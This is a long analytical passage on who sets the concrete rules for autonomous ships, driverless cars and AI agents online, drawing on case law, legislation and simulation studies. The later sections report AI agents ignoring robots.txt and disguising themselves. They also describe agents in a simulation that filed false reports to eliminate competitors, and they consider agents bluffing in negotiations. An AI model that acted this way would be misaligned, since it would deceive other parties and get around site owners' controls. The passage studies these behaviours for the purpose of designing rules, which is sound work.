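A company that trains a driving model on recordings of human drivers doesn't specify a following distance. If those drivers typically stay 1.5 seconds behind the car in front, the model will probably keep about 30 metres at 20 metres per second. To find the distance the model actually keeps, the company has to run it in many situations and measure the gap.

The company still influences the number. If it deletes all recordings in which the driver was less than a second behind the car in front, the model will tend to keep a longer gap. The people who choose which recordings to delete are then helping to set the gap, as the engineer who sets b_min does, though they may think they are only cleaning data. They may not have recorded their reasons, which makes it hard to trace who set the number.

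A developer can also put a formalised rule into the training. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in a simulator and receives a numerical reward or penalty for the results. Müller and colleagues penalised their simulated ship for breaking the give-way rules and rewarded it for reaching its destination. They trained one version on random encounters and others on encounters that an algorithm had designed to make the ship break the rules.

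On random test encounters, ships with ordinary training complied 95.7% of the time, but this fell to 78.3% when Müller and colleagues excluded vacuous cases, in which no duty to give way arose. Ships trained on harder encounters reached about 90% on the same measure, but they arrived at their destinations less often, about 45% of the time compared with 75%. On test encounters designed to provoke violations, compliance was 36% with ordinary training and about 72% with the harder training.

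A ship can be trained on an exact formula for a rule and still break the rule regularly. Its behaviour depends on how large the penalty for a violation is compared with the reward for reaching the destination, and on which encounters it is trained on. The people who choose the penalty, the reward and the encounters therefore help to write the rule that the ship follows in practice.

Krasowski and Althoff's 2024 system is stricter. A separate checker removes every action that would break the formalised rules before the learning program chooses one. In their simulations, the ship never collided or broke those rules. This is regimentation, and it makes authorship clear again, because whoever wrote the checker wrote the rule. But it works only for rules that someone has formalised, and their version covers only two ships at a time. With three ships, COLREG can require one of them to hold its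 course and turn at the same time.

Prakken argues that developers need a formal statement of the law even if they rely entirely on training. The right behaviour often depends on how several rules interact, so a tester can't reliably judge a trained car against one rule at a time. In *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS) and the COLREGS*, Porathe doubts that the IMO would accept a system that keeps learning at sea, because regulators will want to certify that a ship behaves in a predetermined way.

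### Should governments publish a machine-readable code?

A government could choose the numbers and publish them. Five AI, a British developer of self-driving software, called for this in 2019. Its slides, *towards a digital highway code* (Connected Places Catapult), propose a formal version of the Highway Code that is open to inspection. The new version would stay broadly consistent with the existing code, resolve all its ambiguities, and make clear how a vehicle plans to drive.

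The slides also show how hard this would be. The Highway Code tells drivers to wait for a gap large enough to join a road safely, but doesn't say how large. It also tells them to let other vehicles in and out of side roads to reduce congestion, which can conflict with minimising risk. The Law Commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland, which advise on law reform, replied that a digital code might be desirable but would be extremely difficult to produce. Singapore's Technical Reference 68, first published in 2019, makes some road rules more precise for automated vehicles and exempts them from others, such as checking the rear-view mirror before changing lanes.

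Porathe, by contrast, thinks the COLREG treaty should stay general while the algorithms become precise. A treaty full of distances and angles would be very long and would still miss situations. What counts as "early" in mid-ocean is impossible in the Singapore Strait. Ships and training also improve, and courts can adapt general words to new conditions. Builders could instead study tracking data from each area to see how much room ships normally leave one another, and set their thresholds accordingly.

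This is a good argument against putting numbers into the treaty, but it doesn't show that builders should choose them privately. Porathe also insists that autonomous ships be predictable to people on other ships. An officer can hardly predict when a ship will turn if the turning distance is a trade secret and differs from one builder to the next. Porathe hopes that people will learn how autonomous ships behave by watching them, as they do with other machines. That may work on a ferry route, where the same ships meet every day, but not between two ships that meet once in the Indian Ocean.

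Tracking data can also record customs that depart from the rules. Porathe describes a fast ferry between Sweden and Denmark whose crew kept out of everyone's way, including ships that should have given way to it. A builder who took thresholds from that route would program a ship to disregard its stand-on duty. The custom may even be safer there, but a maritime authority is better placed than a company that sells ships to decide whether to copy it.

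An official code makes most sense where other people rely on the number, such as the angle that separates a head-on encounter from a crossing, or the latest point at which a give-way vessel should start to turn. It makes less sense for a rule like driving slowly near a school, where the right speed depends on whether children are nearby. A government could therefore begin with a short list of thresholds that other people rely on and leave the remaining rules in words.

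The main danger is that companies would treat the official number as all that the law requires. A car that kept an official gap of 24 metres in heavy rain would comply with the code but might still be unable to stop in time. Dutch law already addresses this problem for human drivers by placing its general ban on dangerous driving above the detailed rules. The same arrangement would work for machines, but a manufacturer could then follow every official number and still be found at fault, so companies that want a digital code for legal certainty would get less of it than they hope.

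## Who decides which rule gives way when rules conflict?

Even if every rule had an official number, a machine could still be unable to obey all of them at once. Suppose a cargo ship, Alfa, is sailing at 5 metres per second, and another vessel, Charlie, is about to overtake it at 11 metres per second. Alfa must hold its course and speed while Charlie passes. But Bravo is crossing from Alfa's starboard side, so Alfa must also keep clear of Bravo, normally by turning to starboard, and it cannot do that while holding its course and speed.

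The governments that negotiated COLREG wrote these duties for pairs of ships. Rule 2 allows a ship to depart from the other rules to avoid immediate danger, which resolves the conflict if one of Alfa's options leads to a collision. If Alfa could avoid a collision either way, COLREG doesn't rank the two duties. An officer would look at how much room there is and perhaps call the other ships by radio. A programmer has to write a priority order in advance, or at least a method for producing one. *Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (Lercher, Mahesh and colleagues, 2026) points out that many existing programs put the duty to give way first. The developers of those programs have supplied a ranking that governments left out.

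### Ever Smart and Alexandra 1

Courts sometimes decide which rule prevails, but only after a collision. On the night of 11 February 2015, the container ship Ever Smart was leaving the port of Jebel Ali in the United Arab Emirates along a dredged channel. Alexandra 1, a loaded oil tanker, was waiting outside for a pilot, a local navigator who would guide it in. For about 23 minutes, the crews could have seen each other's ships, and the compass direction from one ship to the other, called the bearing, hardly changed. If the bearing stays the same while the distance shrinks, two ships are on course to collide. When they collided, Ever Smart was moving at 12.4 knots and Alexandra 1 at 2.4.

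Alexandra 1 had Ever Smart on its starboard side, so the crossing rule required it to keep clear. But a different COLREG rule requires ships in a narrow channel to keep to the channel's starboard side, and Ever Smart was on the port side. The High Court held that the narrow-channel rule displaced the crossing rule because Alexandra 1 was preparing to enter the channel. The court also held that the crossing rule couldn't apply to a ship without a steady course, and Alexandra 1 had been moving slowly without one. It found Ever Smart 80% liable, and the Court of Appeal agreed. According to Steamship Mutual, a shipowners' insurer, both courts took the view that two conflicting rules cannot apply at the same time.

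The UK Supreme Court unanimously reversed both findings in *Evergreen Marine (UK) Limited v Nautical Challenge Ltd* (2021). On the steady course, the judges reasoned that an officer can measure another ship's bearing with a compass but may not notice small changes in its heading. They also held that the crossing rule gives way only if COLREG expressly says so or there is a "compelling necessity". Such a necessity exists when a ship is on its final approach to a channel and already adjusting its course to enter on the correct side, but not when it is waiting for a pilot, because it can then still stop or turn away.

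The owners of Alexandra 1 had argued that good seamanship could govern a waiting ship instead. The judges replied that it is safer for both crews to know which ship must keep clear than for each to improvise without knowing what the other will do. This is also a good argument for deciding which rules take priority before machines go to sea.

The case then went back to the original judge to divide the blame again. Teare (2022) put 70% of it on Ever Smart, whose master had kept no lookout for the last six minutes. The two owners' losses came to about $11.8 million, so the new division shifted about $1.2 million from one side to the other, after six years of argument about which rule applied.

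Teare also had to decide what counted as "early". He found that the master of Alexandra 1 should have recognised the risk 18 minutes before the collision and acted no later than 13 minutes before it. Thirteen minutes is nearly twice the seven in Krasowski and Althoff's formula for crossings, though they wrote it for open water. The mariners who advised the court thought the give-way ship should have planned to pass at least 0.3 nautical miles away. A developer can learn something from these figures, but they describe one encounter, and the court produced them seven years after it.

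Before the Court of Appeal's judgment was overturned in 2021, the shipping lawyer Roche asked how developers were supposed to program its test of a "sufficiently defined course". Alexandra 1's course had varied between 81 and 127 degrees, and the court hadn't said how much variation was too much. A developer who had picked a limit would have had to delete it in 2021 and then work out how a program should recognise a "final approach". Leading judges had relied on the earlier understanding of the crossing rule since the 1970s, but Teare described it as conventional but now mistaken wisdom. A ship programmed on careful legal advice in 2020 could therefore have been breaking the law a year later.

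Jackson (2022), in *The Application of the Collision Regulations*, expects the ruling to become the leading authority on COLREG and to have influence outside England, but courts elsewhere can still read the treaty differently. Appeals are also too rare for courts to produce a complete priority order. Morley, in *An Alteration of Course?*, calls a Supreme Court appeal on liability for a collision a "once-in-a-generation event", and the last one before the 2021 ruling was in 1976. The 2021 ruling also concerned only two ships, so it doesn't settle what Alfa should do.

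### A decision tree built from case law

Verma, Varghese and colleagues, in *Resolving Legal Ambiguities for Safe MASS Navigation*, tried to assemble a full priority order from COLREG's text and past judgments. Their program works down a list of tiers, and a higher tier normally overrides a lower one:

| Tier | Question |
|---|---|
| 0 | Is there immediate danger? If so, take any proportionate action |
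| 1 | Does a ship have special status, for example because it is fishing? |
| 2 | Is visibility poor? |
| 3 | Is a ship in a narrow channel or a traffic lane? |
| 4 | Is one ship overtaking, or are the ships meeting head-on or crossing? |
| 5 | Do the rules still conflict? If so, the more specific or higher-tier rule prevails |

Three further tiers check that the manoeuvre is safe, send the required signals and record the reasons. The preference for the more specific rule is an old legal maxim, *lex specialis*, which courts apply to many kinds of law.

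In one example, an autonomous ship in a narrow channel is preparing to overtake a slower ship while a third approaches from starboard. Turning to starboard for the third ship could endanger the slower one. COLREG makes the overtaking rule apply "notwithstanding" the other rules, so the program puts that rule first. The autonomous ship does not overtake, but slows down and lets the third ship cross ahead, as a prudent officer probably would.

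The tree is less helpful to Alfa, the slower ship. The word "notwithstanding" means Charlie must keep clear of Alfa whatever other rules apply between them. It doesn't mean Alfa should hold its course for Charlie when doing so endangers Bravo. If a programmer turned "overtaking outranks crossing" into a general ranking, Alfa could keep heading towards Bravo until the emergency tier took over.

The paper by Verma and colleagues also shows how easily case law changes when it is turned into rules for machines. Some passages cite Ever Smart as authority for putting the narrow-channel rule above the crossing rule, but the tier table keeps the crossing rule in force until the "final approach", as the judges decided. A programmer who relied on those passages could build in the interpretation that the Supreme Court rejected, and the court's judgment would then be recorded in the ship's log as the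 authority for it.

They conclude that the tree reproduces expert decisions. But they tested it on only three encounters, which they invented, assumed perfect sensors, and had no separate panel of officers for comparison. The strength of their approach is that a lawyer can read the ranking and find mistakes in it.

### Rulebooks

Anyone who writes a decision tree has to rank almost everything, even on points the law doesn't cover. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) offer a more flexible format, the rulebook, which they used on nuTonomy's self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with priorities among them, but its writer may leave some pairs of rules unranked. Each rule measures how badly an outcome violates it.

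One plan is at least as good as another if, for every rule on which it does worse, it does better on some higher-ranked rule. Suppose a car is passing a cyclist on a narrow road with a solid centre line. None of its plans would hit anyone:

| Plan | Missing from the safe gap to the cyclist | Distance over the line |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 0.5 m | 0 m |
| Cross the line a little | 0 m | 0.5 m |
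| Cross the line further | 0 m | 0.8 m |

If the developer doesn't rank the two rules, either of the first two plans is acceptable. The third is not, because it breaks the rule about the line more than the second plan does and follows the rule about the cyclist's gap no better. If the developer ranks the cyclist's gap above the line, only the second plan is acceptable.

Many developers instead add up penalty points. If the car gets 10 points for each metre missing from the gap and 9 for each metre over the line, it crosses the line. If someone raises the 9 to 11, perhaps to fix a problem at a different junction, the car passes too close to the cyclist. With points, a large enough saving in time can also outweigh some risk of a collision, which cannot happen in a rulebook that ranks safety above time.

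A rulebook shows the order of priority among rules, but someone still has to set that order. Censi and colleagues list law, ethics and local culture among the sources of a car's objectives, so a company that uses their rulebook format may have to decide whether a local driving custom outranks a written traffic rule.

### What regulators fix and what makers add

Lercher and colleagues extend the idea to several ships whose best moves depend on one another. In their scheme, a regulator publishes a guideline, which is a partial order of legal concerns, meaning that some can remain unranked. Their guideline for COLREG puts avoiding collisions above both giving way and standing on, but doesn't rank those two against each other. For any encounter, software then works out which duties each ship owes to which others and ranks those duties according to the guideline.

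Each ship chooses from a list of possible routes. As in the head-on game, a combination of routes is an equilibrium if no ship would strictly prefer to change its route while the others keep theirs. Lercher and colleagues call a combination legal if it is an equilibrium when the ships rank outcomes by the guideline alone. Every ship then breaks the rules as little as it can, given what the others do. They call the whole model a posetal game, after "poset", short for "partially ordered set".

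A ship's maker may refine the guideline by ranking duties that the regulator left unranked. It may also add private goals, such as a shorter route, below all the legal ones. It may not reverse a priority that the regulator has set. Suppose Alfa could avoid a collision either by holding its course, which fails Bravo, or by turning, which fails Charlie:

- Under the guideline alone, either choice is legal.
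- If Alfa's maker ranks giving way first, Alfa turns.
- If the maker ranks standing on first, Alfa holds its course.
- If the maker adds only a preference for short routes, Alfa can use it to choose between routes that do equally well on every duty. It can't use it to justify a route that fails both ships.

Lercher and colleagues prove that refinement can only remove equilibria. If G is the game under the guideline and G′ is the same game after refinement, then:

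`NE(G′) ⊆ NE(G)`

NE stands for the set of equilibria, and ⊆ means "is contained in". If a combination is not an equilibrium in G, at least one ship strictly prefers another route. Refinement preserves every strict preference, so the ship still prefers that route in G′, and the combination isn't an equilibrium there either. A maker's private goals therefore can't turn an illegal combination into an equilibrium, and the regulator doesn't need to know what those goals are. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee that G′ has an equilibrium.

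They checked this in a simulation of three ships in a triangle, where each ship had to give way to one neighbour and hold its course for the other. The guideline allowed 102 equilibria. When the ships were also programmed to favour reaching their destinations quickly, 17 remained. When one maker ranked giving way first, the number fell to 11, and when another maker ranked holding course first, it fell to 6. A regulator can narrow the choice in the same way. In a version with one fishing vessel, a new rule that ranked duties by type of vessel cut the legal equilibria from 92 to 50. In all 42 equilibria it removed, an engine-driven ship failed to give way to the fishing vessel.

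If several equilibria remain, the ships have to pick the same one, as two vehicles do when they meet head-on. Lercher and colleagues assume that the law supplies a score for choosing among them, which they call a social metric. Their metric first compares the severity of any collisions and then adds up the other violations, counting every ship equally. In the encounter between Alfa, Bravo and Charlie, it selected an outcome in which Alfa gave way to Bravo and broke its duty to hold course for Charlie. The guideline did not rank those two duties, so in practice the score determined which one Alfa broke. If a regulator publishes only the guideline, whoever writes the score makes this decision.

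The ships also have to exchange proposals to find an equilibrium without revealing their private goals. In Alfa's encounter, they sent 22 proposals using a method that always finds the equilibrium with the best score. Another method needed about 11 on average but could settle on a worse equilibrium.

Lercher and colleagues simulated seven encounters with two to four ships. No ships collided in the selected outcomes. The ships obeyed every rule in the two simplest encounters and broke 13 duties in total in the other five. An audit classed all 13 violations as "forced", meaning that the ship could not have done better on that duty without doing worse on another that ranked higher or had no set ranking against it. This finding is weaker than the word "forced" suggests, because when neither of two duties outranks the other, a ship can pass the test by breaking either one to satisfy the other.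 The audit also changes only one ship's route at a time, so it can miss solutions in which several ships move differently.

For one of the 13 violations, the audit records that Charlie broke a duty to stand on for Alfa, although an overtaking ship is supposed to keep clear until it is past. The cause is probably the switching of duties that Pedersen and colleagues criticised in Krasowski and Althoff's formulas, which Lercher and colleagues built on. The audit uses the same formulas, so it can't detect this kind of mistake.

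In each of four further tests, one ship ignored the law and sailed straight to its destination at full speed. The public guideline was enough to identify that ship in three of the tests. In the fourth, the ship was Bravo, which had the right to hold its course anyway and so had done nothing illegal.

The simulations are much simpler than real encounters at sea. Each ship committed to a complete route before the encounter began, and Bravo had only four to choose from in the encounter with Alfa. The largest encounter had 164,934 combinations of routes, and that number grows exponentially with the number of ships. An officer on a conventional ship would not exchange computed proposals. The guarantee about changes in the law covers only changes that add to the existing priorities, so it wouldn't apply if governments reversed one. The researchers wrote the guideline themselves because no maritime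 authority has published one. Still, their division of labour is attractive because it would let governments settle the few priorities they agree on without ranking everything.

### Germany's ranking of harms

Germany's legislature has written a partial order of this kind for driverless cars. Under the 2021 amendments to the Road Traffic Act, a car's accident-avoidance system must be designed to avoid and reduce harm. If some harm is unavoidable, the system must consider the importance of what is at stake and give human life the highest priority. If it can't avoid endangering one person or another, it must not weigh them by personal characteristics.

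Under the provision, a car that has to choose between a pedestrian and a parked van must hit the van. If it has to choose between two pedestrians, it may not consider their ages. But the provision doesn't specify whether a car should endanger one person to spare three.

Much of this ranking goes back to an ethics commission that the transport ministry appointed in 2016, chaired by Udo Di Fabio, a former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court. In its 2017 report, the commission put human life above animals and property and rejected any distinction between people by age or sex.

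Germany's constitution makes it difficult to write rules that compare numbers of victims. *Easing the Brakes on Autonomous Driving* (Böning and Canny, 2021) describes a German law that allowed the armed forces to shoot down a hijacked aircraft to save people elsewhere. The Constitutional Court struck it down because human dignity forbids weighing innocent passengers' lives against those of others. Some lawyers infer from the ruling that a manufacturer may not program a car to always steer towards the smaller group.

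One reply is that the programmer doesn't know who the victims will be, whereas the passengers on a hijacked plane are particular people. Böning and Canny reject this, since the court struck down the law itself, which didn't identify any victims either. They suggest programming the car to reduce the risk to everyone under immediate threat. This might save the larger group in a particular case without sacrificing a group chosen beforehand. The approach works well if the car can brake, because braking helps everybody. If the car can only steer left into one person or right into another, reducing one person's risk increases the other's, and the manufacturer still has to choose.

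Another proposal is that the car should always stay on its original path, so that it never actively sacrifices a bystander. Who is harmed would then depend on which way the car happened to be heading.

Böning and Canny don't think the constitution requires parliament to prescribe one solution to such dilemmas. They want the state to prohibit certain programs, such as those that distinguish people by age, gender or skin colour, which leaves manufacturers considerable discretion. They accept that a manufacturer may have to favour its passengers to sell any cars, and they call for openness about how far it does so. Pedestrians have more reason than buyers to worry about cars that favour passengers, because pedestrians bear the risk and have no say in the purchase.

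### Rules that good drivers break

Few drivers ever have to choose between victims, but most occasionally break a traffic rule for a good reason. In 2018 the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission asked the public whether automated vehicles should be able to do the same. They asked about three kinds of behaviour.

One case was exceeding the speed limit within the tolerances police already accept. Police guidance generally recommends no action until a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 mph in a 30 mph zone. An automated car might be safer if it could briefly match the speed of the traffic it was joining. But the police allow a margin partly because speedometers and human drivers are imprecise. A developer who programmed cars to use the whole margin would in effect raise the limit for an entire fleet, without a decision by the authority that set it.

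The Commissions also asked whether a car should be able to mount the pavement to avoid a collision, to let an emergency vehicle pass or to keep traffic moving. Some of these reasons are much stronger than others. A car that stayed off an empty pavement would be hard to defend if it blocked an ambulance, but much easier to defend if it only held up traffic.

The hardest question was whether a car should ever edge through a group of pedestrians, at some risk of injuring anyone who did not move. If a car always waits, people who know this can deliberately hold it up for as long as they like, which may put a passenger in danger. But a car that creeps forward relies on people moving out of the way, and someone who uses a wheelchair or hasn't noticed the car may not move in time.

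The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 contains no list of permitted breaches. It requires only an acceptably low risk of traffic infractions, so which breaches are allowed depends largely on the minister's safety principles and on what the authorities accept from each manufacturer. Germany has a human supervisor approve each breach when the need arises. This suits a car stuck behind a delivery van, but it is too slow for one that has to swerve onto the pavement to avoid a crash. For such emergencies, somebody has to write the exception in advance. They could, for example, rank avoiding a collision above staying off the pavement, but still forbid the swerve unless the sensors show that nobody is on the pavement.

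## Who writes the rules when AI agents deal with each other online?

No single body has the kind of power over AI agents online that lets a government keep an autonomous ship in port, order a recall of driverless cars or reject a stock exchange's rules. These agents are programs built on language models, the technology behind chatbots. They can browse websites, send messages and spend money for a person or company, called the principal. Two agents that interact may come from different developers and serve principals who want opposite things.

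Suppose a buyer tells an agent to get a second-hand bicycle for at most $300, and the seller also uses an agent. The buyer's agent could try to lower the price by claiming it can't go above $200. Some of the rules for this sale come from the developers of the two agents, some from the marketplace that lists the bicycle, and some from the groups behind the protocols that carry the messages. Quite possibly, none of them has decided whether an agent may bluff.

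### What developers decide

A developer can write a specification for how its models should behave and train them to follow it. Ghoroghi describes one training method, Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A business that builds a product on the model then adds a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. In the bicycle sale, the developer might forbid false statements, the business might tell the agent to bargain hard, and the user adds the $300 limit.

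Instructions in a prompt are weaker than a hard-coded norm because a model can misread or ignore them. An agent told to spend no more than $300 will probably comply, but a payment card with a $300 limit prevents it from spending more.

Each developer's rules also cover only its own agents. If one developer forbids bluffing and another allows it, the honest agent may get worse prices, which gives a developer some incentive to loosen its rules. Results also depend on the agents' skill. In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) cite early evidence that weaker agents predictably lose when they negotiate with stronger ones.

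### Who controls the protocols?

Agents from different companies need a common message format before they can bargain. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic created, specifies how an agent connects to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google launched in April 2025, specifies how agents find one another, delegate tasks and exchange results. Each A2A agent publishes an "agent card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. More than 150 organisations back A2A, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026).

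These rules cover the format of messages, so an A2A message can contain a bluff as easily as an honest offer. But the format affects which rules of conduct anyone can enforce. The first stable version of A2A, released in March 2026, added signed agent cards, which let other agents verify an agent's identity. A marketplace that required signed cards would make it harder for a banned agent to return under another name.

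The two protocols have quite different governance. The table compares the Model Context Protocol's published governance rules with A2A's:

| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Two lead maintainers and six other core maintainers | A committee with eight seats |
| Who holds the seats? | Individuals | Google, Microsoft, Cisco, Amazon Web Services, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM |
| How do they decide? | Core maintainers vote, and lead maintainers can veto | One vote per company, with a majority of those present |
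| How many must attend? | No stated minimum | Half the members |

The A2A committee can meet with four companies present, so three can outvote the fourth and settle a question for everyone who uses the protocol. A vote held outside a meeting needs five. The committee was due to choose a permanent way of filling its seats, to take effect in late 2026, 18 months after the project began.

MCP concentrates power in its two lead maintainers, David Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky. They appoint and remove the other core maintainers, and only they can propose changes to the governance rules. Two-thirds of the core maintainers must approve any such change, which is the main check on the lead maintainers' power.

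The Model Context Protocol (MCP) reserves no seats for companies. Its *Maintainer update* (2026) shows that when Clare Liguori, an engineer at Amazon Web Services, became a core maintainer in April 2026, the seat belonged to her rather than to Amazon. She would keep it if she changed jobs, but while she works for Amazon, the company has an interest in how she votes.

Both protocols now belong to the Agentic AI Foundation, which opened in December 2025 under the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source projects. Its top-tier members at launch were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Campus Technology's *Newly Launched Agentic AI Foundation Brings Together Tech Giants* (2025). By August 2026 it had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026).

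Model Context Protocol's *MCP joins Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) explains that the foundation's board controls the budget and admits new projects, while each project keeps control of its technical direction. Joining the foundation therefore doesn't give a member a vote on MCP. Outsiders can propose changes to either protocol, but ordinary people whose agents rely on them have no representative with a vote.

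National laboratories and government agencies joined the foundation in 2026, which lets them contribute to its standards but not approve them. US legislators had barely begun to address agents by July. Pattison and colleagues found mentions of agents in a December 2025 defence act and a May 2026 House spending report, but knew of no state legislation. In June, Senator Mark Warner released a discussion draft of an "AI AGENT Act", which Pattison and colleagues consider close to their own proposals.

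### How websites keep agents out

A site's owner can decide alone which agents to admit. For years, many sites relied on robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away from certain pages. Compliance is voluntary, so sites also looked for signs of automation, such as requests too fast for a human. Pattison and colleagues describe how these defences weakened as some early AI agents ignored robots.txt and disguised themselves, and newer ones became able to operate an ordinary browser in which the user has already logged in.

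Site owners have responded with better barriers and stricter terms of service. The terms commonly forbid bots, automated access and password sharing. Nikita Bier, head of product at the social network X, threatened to ban users who experimented with this kind of automation. Sites may also slow or block agents without telling anyone, and users then can't tell whether the site or the agent is at fault.

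### Amazon's case against Perplexity

Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet with an optional agent that can shop for the user. Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026, Amazon won a preliminary injunction that kept the agent out of Amazon accounts.

The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, lifted the injunction on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, describes the process on which the decision turned:

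1. The user asks the assistant to find a product.
2. The assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers.
3. The servers send back instructions for navigating the site.

The federal law punishes a person who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly, and the judges held that the user accesses Amazon's computers, using the assistant as a tool. Amazon was therefore unlikely to win its federal claim against Perplexity, and its California claim failed for the same reason. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but the court left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

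The ruling is narrow and doesn't give anyone a general right to shop through an agent. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service and try to block them technically. A service that logged in to Amazon from its own servers might count as accessing Amazon's servers, so a developer's legal position could depend on where its software runs. The case went back to the lower court.

Amazon's cloud division has a vote on A2A, a format agents use to communicate. A company can help write that format and still refuse to let a rival's agent into its online store.

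### Three principles for access

Pattison and colleagues want legislators to settle the question of access before platforms and developers settle it privately. They write from the consumer's perspective, and one of them, Boulos, works at the AI company Imbue. They propose three principles: delegation, transparency and proportional restriction.

Delegation means people who are entitled to use a service should normally be able to use it through an agent. Pattison and colleagues compare the agent to a browser, another tool the user chooses. Platforms could reply that they may stop customers from sharing an account with a friend. Pattison and colleagues answer that the friend might otherwise have paid for an account, whereas an agent gains nothing for itself and was never a potential customer.

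That answer overlooks the agent's developer, which may gain a lot. Comet's assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, and a company that receives them could learn which products people compare. Pattison and colleagues say that an agent would exceed its authority if it also collected training data for its developer. But a shop can't see what happens to a screenshot after it leaves the user's computer.

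The transparency principle would require sites to disclose which agents they block or restrict and why, and agents to identify themselves and whoever they act for. On sites that people can visit anonymously, an agent would by default show only that someone had authorised it. This principle is probably the easiest to adopt, because a site could comply without admitting any more agents.

Proportional restriction means a site may restrict agents only to prevent a concrete harm. The restriction must help prevent that harm, be the mildest measure that would work, and not do more harm than good. If agents overload a shop's servers, for example, the shop could limit requests per minute but not ban agents outright. Preventing fraud and protecting safety or other people's privacy would also be legitimate reasons, but protecting the shop from competition would not.

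Platforms have several objections:

- Agents are expensive to serve. Some platforms told Pattison and colleagues that answering one user's query may generate 20 times the traffic of a human visit. The proposal would allow limits based on such costs.
- Open access could help companies that scrape sites for training data. At their peak in 2025, these scrapers produced as much as 32 times the traffic of agents acting for users, by one estimate from Cloudflare's network. Pattison and colleagues would let sites block any visitor that fails to identify itself properly.
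- Agents don't look at advertisements. Pattison and colleagues reply that the law already tolerates ad blockers, and that agents could make small payments for what they read. The comparison is weak if agents replace most human visits, and the payments would have to arrive before small publishers ran out of money.
- Platforms own their infrastructure. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the US Supreme Court held that companies generally have no duty to help competitors. Pattison and colleagues accept that this makes a general right of access unlikely under current law, which is why they want new legislation.

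Large numbers of agents could also overwhelm sites that depend on volunteers. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist began creating and editing Wikipedia pages. Volunteers noticed it quickly, and it admitted to being an AI, but reviewing the work of hundreds of such agents would be a struggle for them. Pattison and colleagues think Wikipedia was right to ban it, and their proposal would also let some online spaces, such as support groups, stay human-only.

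Someone has to judge whether each restriction is proportionate. In the United States, the obvious candidate is the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, but Pattison and colleagues concede that the agency can't simply create a right of access. It could more plausibly act against a site that promises subscribers full access and then secretly blocks their agents.

All three principles mainly concern whether an agent may enter a site. They would let the bicycle marketplace exclude agents that commit fraud, but they don't settle how hard two honest agents may bargain once inside.

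### An experiment in which agents report each other

A marketplace could write its own rules of conduct and ask agents to report violations. Ye and Steinhardt (2026), in *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, tested this idea in three simulations, with norms adapted from existing documents. Agents marketing products on social media had to follow norms based on Meta's advertising policies, chatbots competing for users had to follow norms based on OpenAI's usage policies and terms of use, and agents fishing in a shared lake had to follow norms based on a code of conduct from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization.

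Every agent received the norms in its prompt. Half the agents in each run were "good" and half "bad". Ye and Steinhardt created some of the bad agents by training a language model on bad advice and insecure code, both unrelated to the simulations. They created others by prompting the model to win at all costs or, in some versions, to abuse the reporting system. Each run lasted 15 rounds, and an agent that the system removed earned nothing afterwards.

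In the simplest system, any report removed its target. The retrained bad agents used false reports to eliminate competitors without being taught to. In the marketing and chatbot simulations, good agents disappeared almost as fast as bad ones. In the fishing simulation, the same bad agents reported mostly real violations, probably because removing greedy competitors left more fish for them. When Ye and Steinhardt instead used bad agents prompted to win at all costs, false reports eliminated most of the fishing fleet within three rounds.

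They then compared this system with four others. The scores below are for the retrained bad agents. A higher score means that the system was better at removing violators while sparing compliant agents, and removing agents at random would score 1:

| System | What happens after a report | Marketing | Chatbots | Fishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | The target is out | 1.33 | 1.10 | 3.14 |
| Checked | A small language model checks the report first | 1.89 | 1.89 | 3.76 |
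| Backfire | As in Checked, but a reporter whose report fails the check is out | 1.95 | 0.72 | 4.23 |
| RepVote | The report counts for more if the reporter has a good record | 2.30 | 1.41 | 7.65 |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote, but each false report costs more than the last | 2.76 | 2.39 | 4.47 |

EscRepVote calculates an agent's reputation, r, from its v valid and f false reports:

`r = (2 + v) / (3 + v + k·(1 + 2 + … + f))`

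The number k sets how severely the system penalizes false reports. Every agent starts with a reputation of 2/3, and the system checks a target once the reputations of the agents reporting it add up to at least 2/3, so a new agent can trigger a check alone. If k is 3, one false report cuts a new agent's reputation to 1/3, and a second cuts it to 1/6. It would then take four such agents to trigger a check.

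Ye and Steinhardt tested 12 combinations of simulation and type of bad agent, and EscRepVote came first or second in 11 of them. Backfire did much better in some cases, scoring 6.83 against chatbots explicitly instructed to abuse the system. But it did worse than random removal against the retrained chatbots, partly because it punishes an honest mistake as harshly as a deliberate lie. A marketplace that doesn't know what kind of bad agents to expect would be safer with EscRepVote.

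These numbers come from a simplified simulation. Real agents don't divide neatly into good and bad, and language models played the human users too. A language model also decided which agents had really violated a norm, and it agreed with a more expensive AI judge on 81% to 89% of agents. Removal was the only penalty, and Ye and Steinhardt didn't test whether a clever agent could fool the model that checks reports.

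The experiment also gives the norms more authors. Meta's staff wrote a ban on deceptive advertising, but the checking model determines which advertisements count as deceptive. Whoever chooses k determines how many mistakes an honest agent can safely make.

### A constitution for the agents in a building

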